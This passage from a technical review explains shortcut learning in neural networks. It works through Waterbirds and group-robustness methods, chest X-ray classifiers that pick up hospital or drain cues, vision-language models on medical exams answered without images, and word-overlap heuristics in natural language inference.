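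Changing the optimisation method can remove one form of the bias, but this is not necessarily an improvement. In a two-layer linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, starting with the strongest. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that an idealised version of Muon, a newer method, does not follow this sequence. It also cites evidence that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

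Larger networks have not reliably solved the problem in these experiments. Shah's widest networks still ignored the slabs, and adding depth increased the bias in Hermann's networks. Yang and colleagues found that networks with more weights did not always learn rare cues more easily.

Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, seems to help somewhat by making useful features available from the start. On photographs of birds, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a network without pretraining was less responsive to the core feature than a pretrained one. But Hermann and colleagues saw the effects of availability in pretrained networks too, and in Yang's experiment a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, still learned a false link from ten photographs.

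A network may also contain information about a complex feature that does not show in its answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same joined digits and photographs to examine the top-ranked components of trained networks. The components responded to the photograph, even though Shah and colleagues had found that replacing it did not change the networks' answers.

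## Birds and backgrounds: high average accuracy, poor accuracy on rare groups

Most cues in ordinary data have exceptions, unlike the digit in the joined images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset in which the exceptions are rare. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of open water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, so the background is a good cue even though only the bird determines the label.

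Bird type and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough images to measure accuracy on the combinations that are rare in training. Unless stated otherwise, the average accuracies for Waterbirds below are estimates for the training distribution, calculated by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set.

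Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, using the standard method of minimising average loss. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 60.0%.

### Why the average hardly moves

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, repeated the ordinary training with different settings and reported the accuracy on every group. The last column of the table shows each group's share multiplied by its accuracy.

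| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% | 72.44 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% | 21.23 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% | 2.81 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0.85 |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | | 97.33 |

Liu's network and Sagawa's network both have an average accuracy of 97.3%, but Liu's has a worst-group accuracy 12.6 points higher. If Liu's network got every waterbird on land wrong, its average would fall only to 96.5%. On a test with four equally large groups, it would score 85.4%.

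A rule that used only the background would be right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong for every image in the two rare groups. Sagawa's network came close to this rule when the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data. Its average accuracy was 93.8%, and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

The rare groups differ in difficulty. Landbirds are more than three times as common as waterbirds, so 98.4% of the training images with land backgrounds show landbirds, but only 85.2% of those with water backgrounds show waterbirds. A land background is therefore stronger evidence for a landbird than a water background is for a waterbird.

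After full training, Sagawa's network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. But it had fitted those 56 without learning a rule that worked reliably on new images of waterbirds on land. Puli's linear model did the same with its counterexamples.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Write L_g(θ) for the average loss of a network with weights θ on the training images of group g, n_g for the number of those images, and n for the total. Ordinary training minimises

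Σ (n_g / n) × L_g(θ),

in which the waterbirds on land count for 1.2%. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises

max over g of L_g(θ),

the loss on whichever group is currently worst. This is the same as minimising the loss under the most harmful mixture of the four groups, because no mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst member. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but the finished network classifies new images without one.

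Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift weight between groups gradually. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights sum to 1. After drawing examples from a group, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Suppose four groups start at 0.25 each, η is 0.5, one group has a loss of 2 and the others have a loss of 0.1. After one draw from each group, the worst group's weight is about 0.46.

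This procedure helps little if the network can fit all the training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and the network is nearly optimal whether judged by its average loss or its largest group loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual or by stopping after one pass through the data.

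| Training settings | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the rare groups. A network that can't fit every example will make some errors, and minimising the average loss puts them in the rare groups, where they raise the average least. Group DRO with standard settings still helped on Waterbirds, but it made no difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading cue. Ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

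Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight than its training loss alone would. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings reached 91.4%.

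The average accuracy in that last case was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for the best ordinary network in the same search. Some loss is expected, because the background helps predict the label when test images come from the training distribution.

### Training a second time on the mistakes

Labelling the group of every training image is expensive. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids this by using the mistakes of a first network to guess which images are exceptions. The first network trains in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes. The images it misclassifies form an error set E. A second network then trains on the full dataset with those images repeated λ times, which minimises

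λ × (sum of losses on E) + (sum of losses on all other images).

The limit on the first stage matters because a fully trained network makes no training errors, which would leave E empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes, and worse outside that range. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

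The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only about a fifth of the set. By the paper's figures, roughly half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, for which the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network missed these because waterbirds of any kind are relatively rare in the training set. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%.

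When the researchers replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work mainly by changing each group's weight in training, and it seems to matter little which images within a group the first network misclassified.

### Plain balancing does about as well

If most of the improvement comes from changing the balance of the groups, balancing them directly may be enough. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of doing this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all, and discards 95% of the training data. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often during training.

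They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is a separate set of images for choosing between models. The table compares their worst-group results on Waterbirds with the best figures in the papers that promoted group DRO and Just Train Twice.

| Method | Group labels in training | Earlier paper | Idrissi and colleagues |
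|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 63.7% (Sagawa), 72.6% (Liu) | 85.5% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Reweighting the two bird types | no | | 86.1% |
| Reweighting the four groups | yes | 88.0% (Sagawa) | 87.6% |
| Group DRO | yes | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| Subsampling the four groups | yes | | 89.1% |

Group DRO varied by 3.4 points between runs, so its difference from subsampling could be due to chance. Ordinary training reached 85.5%, more than 20 points above Sagawa's best result for the same method. Both teams used a pretrained ResNet-50, so the wider search over settings probably explains most of the gap. Much of the apparent advantage of the special methods on Waterbirds came from comparing them with a poorly tuned baseline.

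Subsampling also depended less on regularisation than reweighting or group DRO did. When Idrissi and colleagues restricted the comparison to weakly regularised networks, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. A possible explanation comes from the theory of linear models, in which long unregularised training approaches the largest-margin boundary. That boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, so removing examples can move it but giving them more weight doesn't.

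Balancing was not always enough. On MultiNLI, a language dataset in which the misleading cue appears in only a small share of the examples, group DRO beat every other method by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding most of the data to remove such a mild correlation does more harm than good. Fixed weights can also fall short in theory. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points in which group DRO keeps the larger loss to 0.6, while any fixed weighting leads to a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

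### Retraining only the last layer

These remedies all change how the whole network is trained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last layer. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one to the features of held-out images, using equally many images from each group. They used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They repeated the fitting on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results.

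Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The features did not change, so the original network must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds.

Another experiment supports this. The researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths, then tested them on both the usual backgrounds and plain grey ones.

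| Training images | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds match half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Backgrounds match 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Backgrounds always match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised birds about as well as the other networks in pictures with no background. The researchers also found that the network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose that positive scores mean "landbird", a gull contributes −2 and a forest contributes +3. The total is +1, so the network misclassifies the gull as a landbird. If a new last layer halves the background's contribution, the total becomes −0.5 and the network correctly classifies the gull as a waterbird.

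In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure to examine what group DRO changes. Retraining the last layer raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, but slightly lowered a group DRO network's, from 90.6% to 90.0%. The two networks' features were therefore about equally useful, and group DRO had mostly learned better weights for the last layer.

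The problem can also lie in earlier layers. On images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with their natural textures removed, but training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

### Why other networks ignored the complex feature

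Shah and colleagues found networks whose answers and scores did not change at all when the more complex feature changed. Their result differs from the Waterbirds result partly because the researchers measured different things. Shah's shuffling test shows which features affect the output, whereas last-layer retraining, like the probes used on addition, shows what information a new classifier can extract.

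Kirichenko and colleagues tested both on joined images like Shah's, using a network with no pretraining. The upper half was always a handwritten 0 or 1. The lower half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck, and it always determined the label. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, the network scored 0% on the worst group, in agreement with Shah. A new last layer could still recover the lower digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but it did less well with the cars and trucks, which are much more complex than the digits above them. When the upper digit didn't match the label in 1% or 5% of training images, the network learned the lower half well in all three cases.

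Pretraining is another difference, and for Waterbirds it may be the most important. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they trained the other layers on Waterbirds too. Most of the useful bird features evidently came from ImageNet. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds, even with a retrained last layer.

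That result fits the theory in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), which proves that a two-layer convolutional network trained from scratch can learn the spurious feature quickly while barely learning the intended one. So networks do not always learn the intended feature alongside a shortcut. They seem likely to do so if the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut, if the intended feature is not much harder to learn than the shortcut, or if the network already learned the intended feature in pretraining.

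Kirichenko and colleagues also found the problem in natural photographs. They trained a last layer on the features of an ImageNet classifier to recognize nine broad classes of object. It classified 92% of images correctly when the objects were on a black background, but 86% when the background came from another photograph. Retraining the last layer on images with swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such images but slightly lowered it on the original photographs, where the background does help identify the object.

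### The need for group labels

Just Train Twice does not use group labels for training, but it needs them to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Idrissi and colleagues found that every method they tested also lost worst-group accuracy this way, by 10 to 24 points averaged over four datasets. Average accuracy is a poor guide because, as the group table shows, large changes in the smallest group hardly affect it.

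A small number of labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. But the Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful because Sagawa and colleagues balanced its backgrounds. They acknowledge that validation sets are normally drawn at random from the available data, which would make tuning harder and noisier.

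Last-layer retraining benefits even more from this balance, because it trains on the validation images. The validation set has about 1,200 images. If a similar share of them are waterbirds, about 140 show a waterbird on land, more than twice as many as in the training set. The comparison with group DRO is therefore not quite equal, because group DRO uses the validation set only to choose settings.

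Group DRO can help even when the groups are inexact. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

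Someone still has to suspect the right cue or a closely related one. Group DRO protects against any change in the proportions of the listed groups. If a network also relied on a photograph's lighting, and no group reflected lighting, its worst-group accuracy could be excellent even though it failed on birds at dusk. Just Train Twice could in principle find such failures among the first network's mistakes, but without lighting labels, nobody could tune it for those failures or check the result. Unlabelled groups have caused similar problems in medical data, where one disease label can cover several kinds of patient.

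### Large pretrained vision models

By 2022, better pretraining had outperformed the special training methods on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took ConvNeXt Large, a more modern convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, trained it in the ordinary way, and then retrained its last layer. Its worst-group accuracy was 97.2%. A closely related version reached 94% even though its earlier layers were never trained on Waterbirds. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird types as classes, so the researchers warned against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of how well a method learns features.

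Among 78 models trained on Waterbirds, those with higher average accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. Before retraining, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, with little relation to their average accuracy. Models with higher average accuracy had better features, but their answers could depend just as heavily on the background.

The benchmark has remained in use despite the warning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) again uses a pretrained ResNet-50 and treats worst-group accuracy as the main measure. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 91.6% for group DRO and 92.3% for last-layer retraining, almost the same as their original results. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen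 under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes Waterbirds as relatively close to the pretraining data of current vision models. A new method's gain of a point or two with the old ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence of progress.

A model can do badly on rare groups in Waterbirds even if it was never trained on that dataset. CLIP models are pretrained on captioned images and can classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt image network this way, without training it on Waterbirds. The model's accuracy was 75.3% on average and 47.2% on the worst group. Two methods that adjust the model without using labels raised worst-group accuracy to 59.2% and 64.9%. Any link between birds and backgrounds in this model must come from its pretraining data, so balancing the Waterbirds training set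 could not have prevented it.

However, the 47.2% does not prove that CLIP relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that accuracy alone is an inadequate measure of this, because a model may also confuse similar classes, and it tests 18 CLIP variants on images that change one visual factor at a time. The grey-background experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues illustrates the problem. The network trained only on birds against grey could not have learned any link between birds and backgrounds. Yet, apparently because the scenery was unfamiliar, its worst-group accuracy on the usual images was 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained on matching backgrounds 95% of the time.

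A tester can also tell a general-purpose model the intended rule. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) asks Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether a picture shows a landbird or a waterbird, and tells it to ignore the background. This tests whether the model can ignore the background when told to. It may behave differently when a user simply asks for the kind of bird.

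## Chest X-rays: recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The researchers who built Waterbirds chose the misleading cue themselves, so they knew which groups to check. Developers of medical systems often don't know what, besides the disease, distinguishes their images of sick patients from the rest. In three well-documented cases involving chest X-rays, the cue was the hospital, the source of the image, or a treatment the patient had already received.

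### What the area under the ROC curve measures

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare diseases because a program that always answers "no" scores almost perfectly, as always answering "unbalanced" did on random bracket strings. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A detector gives each image a score, and the ROC curve plots the share of sick patients it correctly flags against the share of patients without the disease it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like accuracy, the AUC is an average, in this case over all pairs of one image with the disease and one without, so the most common kind of pair influences it most.

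A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a sensible cut-off. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, GPT-5.4 had the best AUC of the models compared, but its sensitivity (the share of positive cases it caught) was so low that it would have been a poor detector on its own.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested it on X-rays of new patients from those two hospitals and on all the Indiana X-rays, none of which they had used in training.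 The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on data from one hospital did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at its own. The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the joint test but only 0.815 in Indiana.

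Oddly, that network scored much higher on the joint test than on either hospital's part of it. The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. At these rates, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the joint test come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia come from NIH. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has

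AUC = 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.736 + 0.124 = 0.86.

The first term covers the pairs that this program ranks correctly, and the second covers pairs from the same hospital, which the program ties. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and measured 0.861.

The same breakdown explains the trained network's 0.931. On pairs from the same hospital, the network did about as well as one trained at that hospital alone. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have correctly ranked about 98% or more of the pairs in the first term. Its score in Indiana, where every pair comes from the same hospital network, was close to its separate scores at NIH and Mount Sinai. It therefore seems to have read Indiana's X-rays about as well as those from its own hospitals, and the joint test had overstated its ability.

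### How disease rates make the hospital a proxy

The probability that a patient has pneumonia depends on how common it is at the hospital and on what the X-ray shows. In terms of odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it,

odds for this patient = odds at this hospital × strength of the evidence in the image.

The odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658 = 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988 = 0.012 at NIH, a ratio of about 43. If a shadow on the lung multiplied the odds by ten, an NIH patient with such a shadow would have an 11% chance of pneumonia, still lower than the 34% chance for an average Mount Sinai patient. These estimates are correct on the pooled data, so training that minimises the average loss favours a network that can recognise the hospital.

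Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right were especially useful, but not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

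Developing a system for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network could tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

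### Other reasons for a drop

A lower score at another hospital does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's all came from outpatients. Mount Sinai also used a looser standard for labels than the others did, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Such differences could lower the accuracy of a network that looked only at the lungs, or raise it if the outside hospital had clearer cases or more careful labels.

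To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how they divided the cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, joint test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
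| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals' training X-rays had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about equally well on both tests. As the rates moved apart, the networks' joint scores rose and their Indiana scores tended to fall. The patients, scanners and labelling methods came from the same two hospitals each time, so the rise is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a proxy. The fall in Indiana is less certain because only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the most extreme and the balanced training sets overlap (0.552–0.730 and 0.645–0.819).

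### COVID-19 detectors and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near "worst-case confounding" because any consistent difference between the collections also predicts the diagnosis.

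They rebuilt such a detector with DenseNet-121. The positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from scientific papers. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from NIH. Training methods that give rare groups more weight, like those used for Waterbirds, can't fix this kind of dataset, because it has no COVID-19 patients from NIH to give more weight to.

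The researchers made a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. They expected fewer shortcuts because both collections came from the same region and research team.

DeGrave and colleagues found that a network trained on either dataset did much worse on the other. The network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. The network trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on images from its own sources and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

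They then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem, so the size of DenseNet-121 didn't cause it. The labels might also have meant different things. Images in scientific papers probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients' lungs might have looked normal. But when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease, the network trained on those labels still scored 0.973 on its own sources and 0.74 elsewhere.

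The researchers looked for the cues using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the image's edges or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

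The most direct evidence came from editing X-rays by hand. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The estimate for the positive patient fell only from 99.995% to about 99%, so the network also used other features. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised that patient's estimate, but it stayed below 1%.

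An external test can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even on images from new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the body from the front or the back. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the original and the new hospitals, a detector can use it without its score dropping. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease, although their experiments don't give an exact share.

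*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trained a diagnostic model on it. The researchers trained networks that could respond to only one property, such as sharpness, and checked whether they could separate positive from negative images. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Janizek told Physics World that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while using better data had a large one. He and DeGrave recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

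DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department, that clinical use of these detectors was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Some shortcuts work at every hospital because they come from standard medical practice. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A drain is therefore a good sign that the patient has a collapsed lung, but also that a doctor has already found and treated it.

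*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH X-rays to detect 14 conditions. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, close to the published result for this kind of network. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. The network's positive predictions for collapsed lung were correct 90% of the time for patients with drains and 60% of the time for those without.

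An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. If each group's images are compared with the same images of patients without the condition,

overall AUC = 0.8 × (AUC with drain) + 0.2 × (AUC without drain).

If the detector guessed at random on patients without drains, its AUC for them would fall from 0.77 to 0.50, but its overall AUC would fall by only 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05. (The formula gives an overall AUC of 0.906 for the reported values instead of 0.87, so the three published figures probably don't all use the same comparison images.) An emergency department needs the detector mainly for undiagnosed patients, who don't have drains yet and have the least influence on its score.

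Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A single label covers several kinds of patient, and a model does badly on a kind that nobody has labelled separately. Serious diseases are usually rarer than mild ones, so these patients may often be those at greatest risk.

A model can also do worse on some cases for reasons other than a shortcut. A detector for broken hips caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 in one part of the thigh bone's neck. By these figures, those 81 fractures were 13% of the total but accounted for about seven of the roughly twelve it missed. The researchers attribute such gaps to some fractures being rare and some being hard to see.

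The drain result could partly have a similar explanation, because an untreated lung collapse may be smaller and harder to spot. The researchers did not remove drains from images or add them, as DeGrave and colleagues did with markers. Their evidence is the gap between the groups, the radiologist's review and the fact that drains are an obvious cue. This evidence fits a shortcut well but does not show how much of the gap the drain itself causes.

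They also tried to find groups of patients with high error rates automatically. They clustered the images of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features, then compared the clusters' error rates. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of patients had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. This difference could have alerted someone who had never thought of drains. The same method did not separate the relevant groups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

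### Answering medical questions without the image

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can answer exam questions about medical images. They may also use another shortcut, inferring the answer from the wording. Researchers check for this by removing the image and asking again. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports such a test on small models with four-option questions, where random guessing would average 25% accuracy.

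| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.7% | 32.9% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 41.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 39.2% | 32.3% |

All four used the images. But Qwen3-VL-4B kept about 40% of its advantage over guessing without them, and Phi-3.5-vision kept about half.

Some of what remains may be legitimate, since exam questions often describe the patient's symptoms and a doctor would use those too. A correct answer based on the answer choices alone is harder to defend. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Polish specialist exams with the image, the question or both removed. Models still beat chance when they saw only the answer choices. They also got more useful information from the question than from the image, and did worse on questions that depended mainly on the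 image.

Larger models vary in how much they depend on the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) selected 60 questions from an Italian medical exam that explicitly required the image, then replaced each image with a blank one. According to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25% but that of three other models by less than 10%. With only 60 questions, the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

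A model can use the image even when removing it barely changes accuracy. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing exams, compares each model's answers to 2,579 questions with and without the image. The change in accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right only with the image minus the share it gets right only without it. If these shares are 15% and 12%, accuracy changes by 3 points, although adding the image changed whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions.

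The chest radiography paper also compared multimodal models, which were given the image, with language models given only the question. A text-only model beat the multimodal models on one set of questions, in which every finding was present, but every system that used the image beat the text-only model on questions that needed it. The multimodal models could therefore get useful information from an X-ray, but a high score on the first set would not have shown this.

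Training may increase a model's dependence on text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on written medical questions alone can match or outperform training on questions with images, even when the test includes images. It hypothesises that such training raises scores while making the model's answers depend less on the images.

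## Language tasks: word overlap, sentence patterns and other surface cues

In tasks made entirely of text, parts of the wording can predict the answer without determining it. Researchers have studied such cues closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither.

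### Three ways to guess that a sentence follows

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and they described three versions of this shortcut.

| What the hypothesis repeats | The shortcut gives the right answer | The shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words, in any order | The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
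| An unbroken sequence of words | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| A grammatically complete phrase | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

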